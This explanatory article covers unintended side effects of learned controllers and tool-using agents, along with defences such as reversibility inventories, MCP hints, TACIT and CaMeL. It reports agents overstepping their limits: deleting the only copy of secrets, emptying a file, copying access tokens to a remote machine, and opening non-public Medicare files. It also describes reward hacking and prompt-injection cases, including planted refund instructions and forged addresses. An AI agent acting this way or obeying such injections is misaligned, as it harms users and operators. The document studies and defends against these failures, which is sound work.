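# Keeping learned controllers and tool-using agents free of unintended side effects

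## What a side effect is and why learned systems cause them

A side effect is any change an action makes beyond its intended result. A delivery robot can reach the right door but scratch the lift on the way. A program that tidies a folder can delete the only copy of a file that someone still needed. Engineers have long dealt with side effects in all kinds of machines. Side effects have become a research subject in artificial intelligence because developers now train systems instead of programming each step, then let them act with little supervision. Some of these systems steer robots and vehicles. Others are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, which developers have connected to software that sends email, moves money and changes files.

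Many side effects are harmless, and some are welcome. The problem is unintended side effects, meaning those the person who set the task did not ask for and would not have approved.

### Two meanings of the term

In programming, a side effect is anything a function does besides returning a value. A function that only calculates a total from a price and a tax rate has no side effects, so programmers call it pure. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "pure" for functions that cannot write to a file, send a network request or perform any other side effect. Intended effects count too. Saving a document is a side effect, even though it is usually the reason for running the program.

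In AI safety, a side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not call for. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of a system's actions in addition to the intended ones.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a colleague, and it does. A programmer would call sending the email a side effect, because a message has left the program. In the safety sense it isn't one, because the user asked for it. If the assistant also copies in the colleague's manager without being asked, that is a side effect in both senses.

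A computation that only returns a value changes nothing outside itself, so it can do no damage until something acts on that value. Every unintended side effect of a software agent therefore comes from an operation that a programmer would also call a side effect. Engineers can list those operations, but they can't tell from the code alone which uses of them the user wanted. Robot movements can't be separated this way, because every movement changes something.

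In the safety sense, whether a change is a side effect also depends on the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system whose objective is to make an omelette. The system has to break eggs irreversibly, but breaking them is part of the task. A large or permanent change is therefore not necessarily a side effect.

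### How indifference gets into an objective

Part of the difficulty is older than machine learning. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a series of actions reaches a goal. In one of their examples, a caller looks up a number in the phone book and dials it, which should lead to a conversation. The proof failed because nothing in the premises established that, after looking up the number, the caller still had a telephone and the other person was still at home.

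McCarthy and Hayes had to state this as a premise, and they saw that every further action would require more such premises. This is called the frame problem. With *n* actions and *m* fluents (properties of a situation that can vary over time), a designer might have to write down *mn* such conditions. Twenty actions and 500 properties make 10,000 statements, most of which record only that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

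One proposed solution to the frame problem is to list what each action changes and assume by default that everything else stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the term "common sense law of inertia" for the assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default keeps the description short, but its conclusions are only as accurate as the list of changes. If the designer forgets to list that a long call drains the battery, the program will conclude that the battery is still full.

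McCarthy and Hayes had a similar problem when they tried to state the conditions under which a phone call would succeed. The page might be missing from the phone book, or the telephone system might be out of order, and the list of possible exceptions has no end. They called "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" an important problem for artificial intelligence, and warned that their ideas for dealing with it were very tentative.

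Nearly fifty years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described a related gap in systems that learn. The paper deals largely with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, a numerical score that the designer defines. It argued that an objective covering one task in a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" about everything else in it, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way.

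A small calculation shows how this works. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes people on the pavement. Let the reward be minus the travel time *T* in seconds, and suppose (the figures are invented) that the trip takes 300 seconds at full speed and 304 if the car slows down. Write *W* for the number of people it soaks. The designer's formula is

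R = −T, which is the same as R = −T − 0 × W.

Full speed scores −300 and slowing down scores −304, so training favours full speed, however many people stand by the puddle. The formula is the same whether the designer deliberately gave pedestrians a weight of zero or never thought about them, so training produces the same behaviour in both cases.

More training does not help prevent side effects. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes them among the problems that come from a wrong objective, which lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. The designer can add a penalty for splashing, and then one for the next thing, but it may not be feasible to identify every possible disruption in advance. According to the paper, the designer's intended objective is closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has a ready formula for that.

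Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are more likely to be bad than good because they tend to disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. People arrange furniture, files and accounts for reasons, and a change made without regard to those reasons will more often spoil something than improve it. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it, and it applies only to side effects on average.

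Amodei and colleagues mention a link between side effects and the frame problem in a footnote, as an intuition, and Krakovna and colleagues state it in a sentence. The two problems differ in that the 1969 program lacked facts about what stays the same, whereas a trained controller could predict that the pedestrian will get wet and still drive on, because its objective doesn't penalize that outcome. They are alike in that most things do, or should, stay as they are, and no designer can write them all down.

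Ignorance also causes side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that they can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The risk that a vacuum cleaner would catch the hair of someone lying on the floor became known only after the product went on sale in Asia. Better information can cure such ignorance, but it doesn't help when a controller's objective doesn't penalize the damage.

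### Controllers and agents

Two kinds of learned system raise the problem in somewhat different forms. The first is the learned controller, a policy that maps observations to actions and is trained rather than written by hand. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, at each time step *t* the controller receives the state *s*ₜ, outputs an action *a*ₜ drawn from its policy π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), and receives the reward r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The actions may be as small as a turn of a wheel, and the objective is an explicit formula that an engineer can inspect and change.

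A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop, whose outputs include calls to software that reads or changes external systems. Its task is usually given in a sentence or two from the user rather than as a formula. The model has to infer the authorization boundary, meaning the set of changes that the request permits, whether stated or implied. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Overeager Coding Agents* that users rarely list what is off-limits. In their experiments, agents that write and run code overstepped more often when the passage spelling out the permitted scope was removed from otherwise identical prompts. Requests in ordinary English can therefore have the same gap that Amodei and colleagues found in reward functions, because they leave out much of what the agent should not change.

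Training may also make side effects more likely. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) notes that Moonshot AI has reported "excessive proactiveness" in its model Kimi K3 and speculated that training on long tasks is the cause. This explanation is a developer's guess about its own product, and it leaves open how much of the behaviour comes from training and how much from vague requests.

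### The loop, and a refund

Take an invented online shop. An employee asks an agent to refund 40 pounds on one order and let the customer know. The agent has three tools: it can read orders, call a payment service and email the customer. Around the model runs an ordinary program, the harness, which carries out the tool calls and returns the results. One run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the employee's request and a description of the three tools.
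2. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the order-reading tool and gives the order number.
3. The harness reads that text, runs the lookup, and adds the order's details to what the model receives next.
4. The model outputs a call to the payment service for 40 pounds. The harness sends it, the money moves, and the service's confirmation comes back to the model.
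5. The model outputs a call to the email tool, and the harness sends the message.
6. The model writes a closing reply to the employee with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

In the system that Odersky and colleagues built, the model writes a short program instead of making single calls, and a compiler checks the program before anything runs. The model still only produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into changes in the world, so a developer can put a check between the proposal and its execution. The drawback is that the model learns what happened only from what comes back to it. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, nothing in the model's input shows that the customer already has the money.

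The agent can do the job and still do harm in several ways. It may see no confirmation, send the 40-pound refund again, and leave the shop paying out 80 pounds. It may read the customer's other orders, find a similar complaint on two of them, and refund those as well. If the order was a present and the record holds two email addresses, it may email both the buyer and the recipient, spoiling the surprise and revealing the price. In each case the order shows a refund of 40 pounds and the customer has an email, so a check for those two things would pass.

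*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, identifies side effects by taking the changes an agent made and removing those the request authorized, along with a few bookkeeping changes. The remaining changes are "collateral damage", which occurred in 15.2 per cent of runs across 11 models. For the refund, the authorized changes are the payment of 40 pounds on that order and the message to that customer. If a request is ambiguous, the benchmark counts no changes as authorized, because the agent should ask before it changes anything.

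A change outside the set need not be harmful, and the benchmark does not classify it as harmful. An agent might add the note "refund issued" to the order, which the employee did not mention but most employees would welcome. The note is a side effect, though hardly an unintended one, and it would still count as a fault under a strict reading of the request. Somebody has to decide which unrequested changes are acceptable, and reasonable people will disagree.

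Researchers have built test cases with the same structure as the refund example. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to append one file to another with a script that would not add the same lines twice if run again. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. The researchers call this "harmful success" and worry that the visible success reassures users, who then don't notice the damage. Qu and colleagues casually asked four agents to tidy a folder that held some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a set of live passwords and keys. Three agents deleted that file.

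### Other failures that look similar

Several other things can go wrong with an agent that holds a payment tool, and the remedies differ.

| Failure | What sets it apart | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended side effect | The request is honest and nobody interferes, but the agent changes something outside it | The agent also refunds two other orders |
| Misuse | The person giving the instructions wants the harm | A dishonest employee has the agent refund a friend |
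| Prompt injection | A third party plants instructions in text that the agent reads | A note in the order record tells the agent to refund 400 pounds |
| Reward hacking | The system gets its score without doing what the designer meant | The agent marks the order "refunded" and pays nothing |
| Failure at the task | The requested result does not come about | The agent refunds 4 pounds |

Reward hacking is easy to confuse with a side effect because both come from a badly chosen objective. Amodei and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess, which leaves the room uncleaned. If the robot instead cleans the room properly but breaks something on the way, it has done its task and the breakage is a side effect.

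Lim and Neo also distinguish overeagerness, in which an agent is still trying to achieve what the user wants, from scheming or sabotage, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. Their examples of overeagerness include a case that OpenAI reported about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked the model only to keep a job alive, and it copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the stalled job.

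The categories can overlap. An agent that refunds the wrong order has failed at the task and also made a change that nobody asked for, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts such a change as collateral damage whether or not the agent reaches the goal. The cause is not always clear from the damage. Odersky and colleagues list misalignment, prompt injection, hallucination (when a model confidently produces false statements) and simple error among the reasons agents misuse tools, and any of these could lead to a second payment of 40 pounds. A payment service that refuses a second refund on the same order would stop all such payments, while clearer instructions from the employee would prevent some of them.

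## Listing what an agent's actions can change

The harness in the refund example runs only the tools that a developer has connected to it, so the shop can work out much of what might go wrong before the agent handles its first order. The developer lists what each tool can change, whether anyone could undo the change, and what would happen if the same call went out twice. Each entry has to cover everything the tool can do, because the model chooses the arguments and may choose ones nobody expected. If the payment tool accepts any amount, the inventory should record that it can pay out any amount, even if most refunds are about 40 pounds.

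### The classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate what an agent knows from what it has done, to study what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is halfway through it. What they call the agent's epistemic state consists of its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered so far. The harness can always rewind this state by cutting off the latest part of the text that the model receives. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, and the harness can rewind only some of them. If the employee lowers the refund from 40 pounds to 30 before the harness has sent the payment call, deleting the call is enough, but deleting text cannot recover money that has already left the shop's account.

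An inventory can sort actions by their effect on the world state:

- A **read-only** action changes nothing. Looking up an order is an example.
- An **idempotent** action has the same effect whether the harness carries it out once or several times. Marking an order "refunded" twice leaves it marked "refunded".
- An **exactly reversible** action has an inverse that restores the earlier state, as unsetting a flag does after setting it.
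- A **compensable** action has no exact inverse, but a later action can leave things in an acceptable state. An airline may cancel a ticket for a fee.
- An **irreversible** action has no compensation, or none at a bearable price. Deleting the only copy of a file belongs here.

Zhai and colleagues use four classes and give the name "idempotent" to actions that change nothing, which is not what most programmers mean by the word. The software documentation of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has the ordinary meaning: repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The formula in *Revisable by Design* is also the ordinary one,

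exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a),

which means that doing *a* twice amounts to doing it once. Deleting a file satisfies this formula, and so does marking an order "refunded", yet both change the world. Idempotence tells a developer whether the harness can safely repeat a call. It says nothing about undoing one, so an idempotent action may also be reversible, compensable or irreversible.

An action's class limits what anyone can do after a mistake. Undoing an exactly reversible action usually takes few resources, and compensating for an action always takes some. If an irreversible action conflicts with what the user now wants, no later step can fully satisfy the user. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner or a stronger model cannot make a mistake easier to repair once the agent has acted. A developer can do so only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for instance by adding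 a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

They also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. In their tests, DeepSeek-V3 planned events, arranged travel and prepared reports with simulated tools, and the instructions changed partway through. Their method goes back to the first hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for what followed and plans again from there. It scored 3.70 out of 5 for quality when the ratio was 1, and 2.92 when the ratio was a quarter. The score of an agent that knew about the change from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so having to undo actions explains only part of the drop. A separate instance of DeepSeek's model gave the scores.

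The ratio is a crude guide to danger because it counts every tool equally. An agent with nine lookup tools and one that erases a disk has a ratio of 0.9.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older definition used in automated planning, where programs search for a series of actions that reaches a goal. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that came before it. This is broader than requiring a single action that undoes the first, since restoring the state may take several steps. Reversibility also depends on which actions are available. Moving a file to the recycle bin is reversible for an agent that has a restore tool, while an agent without one needs a person's help.

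The planning definition also suits learned controllers. For example, a robot that can push a box but not pull it cannot retrieve the box from a corner. A controller has no short list of tools for a developer to label, but Kang and colleagues mention reinforcement-learning research in which the system learns from experience to estimate whether it can return to an earlier state.

### The refund agent's tools

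The refund agent has three tools, and one question settles the class of each.

| Tool | Question that decides the class | Class | If the same call goes out twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Does the lookup change any record, or anything outside the shop? | Read-only, if it does not | Nothing further changes |
| Call the payment service | Can the shop get the money back? | Compensable if the customer agrees to return it, otherwise irreversible | The customer receives 80 pounds, unless the service rejects duplicates |
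| Email the customer | Would a second message put things right? | Compensable for a wrong date, irreversible for a spoiled surprise | The customer receives two emails |

None of the agent's tools that change anything is exactly reversible, and the agent's reversibility ratio is one third. Exact inverses are rare in other businesses as well. Kang and colleagues classified the tools of a simulated airline and found none that exactly undid another. They treated rebooking a cancelled flight as compensation rather than an exact reversal because it creates a new reservation number.

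The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Kang and colleagues put outgoing messages in their irreversible band, along with deliveries and hand-offs to a human. Both choices are defensible, since a correction can fix a wrong date but can't undo the disclosure of a secret. A developer who has to choose one label for the email tool should choose irreversible, because the label has to apply to every message the model might write.

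POLAR turns such labels into a score. A person first writes down how each tool's effect could be undone. Before a call that would change something, a program looks for a sequence of undoing steps and scores each step between 0 and 1. A step that exactly reverses an effect scores *w*, that person's confidence in the label. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss that remains after compensation, such as a fee. An irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. With invented values of 0.9 for confidence and 0.2 for loss, a compensating step would score 0.72, and the program would refuse the call. The program never tests the undoing steps, so a high score means only that the labels describe a way to undo the call.

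Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen model-domain combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, but five of the six did worse in retail. The tools that the gate blocked most often in retail handled returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the tests did not measure how much damage the gate prevented. In one airline comparison, a version that recognised only exact inverses, and therefore blocked almost every change, gained about as much as the full system, so the benefit may have come from blocking calls in general rather than from judging their reversibility.

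The retail results show the danger of treating irreversible actions as unauthorized. The £40 refund is hard to reverse, but it is exactly what the employee asked for. An inventory entry records how much harm a mistaken call would do, but whether the call is authorized depends on the request.

### Why one label per tool is not enough

A tool's effect depends on its arguments. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that writes text to any file path the model supplies. Writing to a test file in the user's project folder is ordinary work. The same tool can also write to the file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal, where a mistake could affect everything the user later does there.

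The effect also depends on the state of the world when the call arrives. An agent can undo the creation of a file by deleting it, but if the tool overwrote an existing file of the same name, deleting the new one will not bring back the old contents. POLAR allows for such cases with a class of actions that count as reversible only while a stated condition holds, and the program checks that condition against the current records.

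Two harmless-looking tools can do damage together. Adam and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a private key, the agent publishes the key too. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Copying a file within one computer is easy to reverse, but once the key is public, its owner has to replace it.

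The inventory needs an entry for each kind of call, with notes on the conditions and on the agent's other tools. A shell would need an endless list of entries because it runs any command the model writes. The cautious approach is to put the shell in the same class as the worst change it can make. Narrower permissions can then lower that class.

### Hints from the people who supply the tool

Many developers connect tools that somebody else wrote and have to rely on the supplier's description. Under the Model Context Protocol, programs called servers offer tools to the software around the model, called the client. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name and metadata describing its schema, the form its inputs take. A server can also attach four hints about the tool's behaviour. The maintainers of the Model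 Context Protocol (2026) explained these hints in a March blog post. The charter of the protocol's group on such annotations lists the same four as the current set.

| Hint | What "true" means | What the client should assume without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, rather than only add to them | True |
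| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as other people's websites | True |

By default, a tool with no hints counts as one that may do damage, and may do more if called again. However, many servers supply no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The hints do not match the classes of action very well, and none of them covers reversibility. A refund adds a payment to the shop's records and deletes nothing, so a supplier could reasonably mark the payment tool as non-destructive, even though the shop may be unable to recover the money. Sending an email also adds something without deleting anything.

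The larger difficulty is that a hint may be false. A server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. The specification does not guarantee that hints describe tools faithfully, and it requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, a Java documentation page, likewise tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

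A developer taking inventory loses little by accepting an unknown server's hint that a tool is destructive, but if the server marks the tool as read-only, the developer needs other evidence before letting the agent use it without asking. The maintainers advise using hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and relying on network controls or sandboxes for anything that must be guaranteed.

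### Finding a tool's effects in its code

The program itself is one source of better evidence. Adam and colleagues describe a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but which also sends usage statistics over the network, including the size of the text it has written. A company with secret code might care about that side effect.

Their system uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers every path that the program could take:

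1. The analyser follows the tool's code from its starting point and looks for calls to library functions that write files, contact the network or have other outside effects.
2. It produces a short summary of the effects it has found. For the file-writing tool, the summary shows that the text may end up in a file and may also influence what the tool sends over the network.
3. A program on the user's side compares the summary with a policy for the current task, and blocks the call if the policy forbids any of the effects.

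This kind of analysis cannot determine which file the model will name, so on its own it must reject even harmless writes. Under this approach, the tool's developer must therefore wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual location or address when the call runs. A second analysis confirms that the sandboxes are in place and that the tool's code does not alter their settings.

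The preliminary experiments covered three situations, each in a version the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect. The researchers recorded sessions with two Claude models and replayed them under different protections. With no protection, every call went ahead, which was right in three of the six cases. A single sandbox around the whole tool server also gave the right result in three. Static analysis alone was right in five, and its one error was blocking a file write the user wanted. Combining static analysis with small sandboxes gave the right result in all six.

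Six cases chosen by the system's designers show that the idea can work, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary use. The researchers added the hidden statistics to the tool themselves, and they assumed that a correct policy was available for each request. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make such analysis easier than in Python or JavaScript. A complete system would also need proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined.

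The analysis also does not cover what happens inside other systems the tool calls, such as a database, a shell command or a web service. For the refund agent, it could show that the payment tool contacts the payment company, but not what the company's computers do with the request. The shop would still have to ask the company whether a second identical request pays the customer again.

### Why reading is not harmless

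Read-only operations can leak passwords and keys or help someone prepare a later attack, but developers are often tempted to guard only the actions that change something. The safety checker in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) takes roughly this approach. It runs read-only commands on the user's real computer to gather information and has a language model simulate the rest. Lin and Milani Fard assume that reading is safe, but acknowledge that it may not be because of these risks.

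A secret is easier to leak once it is in the model's context. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection in a web page or calendar entry can make it read private data and send it out. A tool that searches a mailbox is therefore more dangerous in an agent that can also send messages. Some reading tools can send information out by themselves, because fetching a web page transmits its address, which the model can write to include a secret.

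Reading data can also cost money, since some services charge for every query and an agent stuck in a loop may make thousands. Zhai and colleagues don't count computing time or the text a model processes as part of the state, because neither can be recovered. That makes sense for deciding how far to rewind an agent, but whoever runs the agent still has to pay for both.

An agent can commit a breach just by reading a file. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as SBS News and The Straits Times reported. Under the classification in *Revisable by Design*, opening a file leaves the world unchanged and needs no undoing. Rewinding an agent would remove the file's contents from its context, but would not make the access authorized or recall anything the agent had already passed on.

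An inventory should therefore record what data each read-only tool can access, as well as what the other tools can change. The refund agent's order lookup might return one order, or every order any customer has placed, with names and home addresses. Both versions are read-only, but the employee's request needs only the first.

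## Separating reasoning from action

Once developers know what each tool can change, they next decide which part of the system can make those changes. In one much-studied design, the model can reason freely but cannot act directly. The model, or a program it writes, outputs a description of the actions to take, and a separate program called an interpreter determines whether to carry them out.

An ordinary harness already separates the model's text from any action, but many harnesses run whatever they receive. Some connect the model to a shell, where one line of text can erase a disk. The separation protects people only if the model has no other way to act on the outside world and the program that interprets its text can reject actions.

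### What programming languages offer

Programming language designers have long tried to separate calculation from action, because programmers can reason about pure code much as they reason about school algebra. Bao and Rompf (2025), in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, observe that purity seems to have no universally agreed definition. Their informal definition requires that code finishes, always gives the same result for the same inputs, and has no effects. Looking up today's exchange rate changes nothing, but it is not pure under this definition because the answer depends on the day.

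A programmer can write a payment as a pure function. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) does this for a simulated bank. Its `send_money` function takes a recipient, an amount, a subject, a date and the bank's current state, and returns the next state, in which the payment has happened. The security rules apply later, when the interpreter executes the agent's final plan for the real world.

The programming language Haskell separates calculation from action in its types, the labels a compiler uses to track what kind of value each piece of code produces. A function of type `Order -> Money` can only calculate, while one of type `Order -> IO Receipt` may contact the payment company. But code that Haskell treats as pure calculation may still run forever or stop with an error, as Bao and Rompf point out. The `IO` label records only that code may act. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, notes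 that Haskell carries out such actions without any step that authorizes them.

An effect system is more specific, because it records which effects a piece of code may have. Bauer and Pretnar (2013), in *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers*, write a type as A ! Δ, where A is the kind of result and Δ is the set of operations that the code might call. A refund step that could contact the payment service and do nothing else would have the type

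Receipt ! {payments#refund}.

In the programming language Eff, calling an operation suspends the program and passes the request to a handler instead of performing the effect directly. The handler determines what happens and can then resume the program. A shop could run the same refund code with a handler that pays the refund, one that only adds the request to a list, or one that rejects it.

A capability is a value that code must hold in order to cause an effect, such as an open file or a connection to the payment service. Code that never received the payment connection cannot pay anyone, if the language offers no way to forge that connection. Some compilers track capabilities in types, so each function's type shows which capabilities it holds. Bao and Rompf compared simple versions of effect systems and capability tracking and found that each recognises some pure code that the other misses.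 For example, capability tracking can fail to recognise that a function is pure if it mentions the payment connection but never uses it.

The refund step looks like this in pseudocode when the code acts directly:

```
def handle(order):
    if order.complaint_is_valid:
        payments.refund(order.id, 40)        # the money moves here
        email.send(order.buyer, "We have refunded £40.")
```

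With the decision separated from the action, it becomes:

```
def plan(order):                             # returns a list, changes nothing
    if order.complaint_is_valid:
        return [Refund(order.id, 40),
                Email(order.buyer, "We have refunded £40.")]
    return []

for action in plan(order):                   # the interpreter
    if not allowed(action, request): stop
    if not carry_out(action): stop
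```

The shop can call `plan` repeatedly without paying anybody, and a tester can read the list it returns. The interpreter can compare each entry with the employee's request before any money moves. However, `plan` has to write the email before anyone knows whether the payment has gone through. The interpreter therefore stops at the first refusal or failure, so the customer does not receive a false message.

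### TACIT: checking the agent's code before it runs

Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types) for agents whose model may be careless or even hostile. It is meant mainly to prevent leaks, which a sandbox cannot prevent if it lets the agent both read secret files and use the network.

A request goes through TACIT as follows:

1. The model, which runs in the cloud, writes a short program in the language Scala and sends it as the argument of a tool call.
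2. The Scala compiler checks the program in a "safe mode", which forbids features that would let code lose track of a capability.
3. If the program passes, a local process runs it. The program can reach files, commands and the network only through a small library.
4. The model receives the program's output, or the compiler's error message, and can write another program.

The library grants narrow, temporary access. `requestFileSystem` opens one folder for the length of a block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry that access out of the block. The agent may use only the commands and network addresses on explicit lists.

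Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent cannot open. It can, however, pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. The method accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. Suppose that `complaints` is a classified text and `log` is a file the agent may write to. The compiler accepts this:

```scala
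val wantsRefund = complaints.map(text => text.contains("refund"))
```

It rejects this:

```scala
val wantsRefund = complaints.map { text =>
  log.write(text)
  text.contains("refund")
}
```

The rejected function has the type `String ->{log} Boolean`, where the braces list the capabilities it holds. The `map` method requires `String -> Boolean`, with no capabilities. The compiler would also reject a function that wrote only the word "done", because it does not check whether a particular write would reveal anything.

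If the agent prints `wantsRefund`, it gets back `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the answer. When a task needs more than simple code, such as summarising a secret report, the agent can send the wrapped text to a second, trusted model on the user's side, which returns its answer in the same wrapper.

The researchers tested for leaks by giving agents a software project with a database, classified documents and a folder of access keys. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user asked for secrets outright or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither of the two models tested revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

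The wrapper did not prevent useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary trials with it and 83.3 per cent without it, though the researchers suspect that their turn and time limits explain some of the gap. MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it. Writing Scala also did not seem to harm agents' performance in general. On simulated customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax dropped from 43.3 per cent with ordinary tool calls to 41.7 per cent with Scala.

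The perfect security score follows largely from the design, since an attack on the wrapper would have to exploit a fault in one of TACIT's trusted parts: the compiler, the library, the process that runs the code, or the second model. The compiler's capability tracking is still experimental. Odersky and colleagues cite machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but there is not yet a full argument that safe mode provides the guarantees claimed for it. Any external command the agent starts runs outside the compiler's checks.

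TACIT also does little to stop an agent from making the wrong change with access it legitimately has. The library's file object has a `delete` method, so an agent with access to a folder can delete the only copy of a file in it. If the shop supplied its payment service as a capability, a second refund of 40 pounds would pass the compiler's check as the first did. The researchers do not claim to prevent such mistakes, and their safety tests counted leaked secrets and successful attacks, not mistaken deletions or payments.

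### Splitting the model in two

Another approach divides the reasoning between two models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes this design to resist attacks such as an incoming email that tells an assistant to delete all the user's messages. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an instruction planted there can mislead only a model that cannot act.

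An attacker can still corrupt the values that the quarantined model passes back. Suppose an employee asks the agent to email a customer at the address in the order notes, and an attacker has planted a false address there. The quarantined model extracts that address and the agent emails a stranger, even though no steps were added to its plan.

Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL separates the order of the steps from the data they use:

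1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan before the system opens any untrusted data. According to TechSpot, the plan is code in a reduced version of Python, with lines such as `email = get_last_email()`, so the planner handles the name of the email and never its text.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When a step needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
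3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call it checks those origins against a policy, and it can block the call or ask the user.

The false address now carries a record of its origin, and a policy can forbid sending mail to an address from an untrusted note.

A system can also restrict untrusted data to supplying a single value. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. An attacker has edited the notice to include an instruction to change the recipient's account. Under the system's contract for the task, only the rent increase of 100 euros can come from the notice, and the account comes from the bank's records. The attacker cannot redirect the payment but could still make the user overpay by forging the increase, unless another rule caps it.

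Such protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and compared their results with the published ones for CaMeL. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
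|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Office work | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| Messaging | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

Each system let through one attack in 1,926. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it does not show how many tasks either system failed because of its protections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's performance "comparable" to that of an agent without it. But in a separate test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of tasks and let 2.5 per cent of attacks succeed, while a defence called PromptArmor completed 90 per cent of tasks and let 7.5 per cent of attacks succeed.

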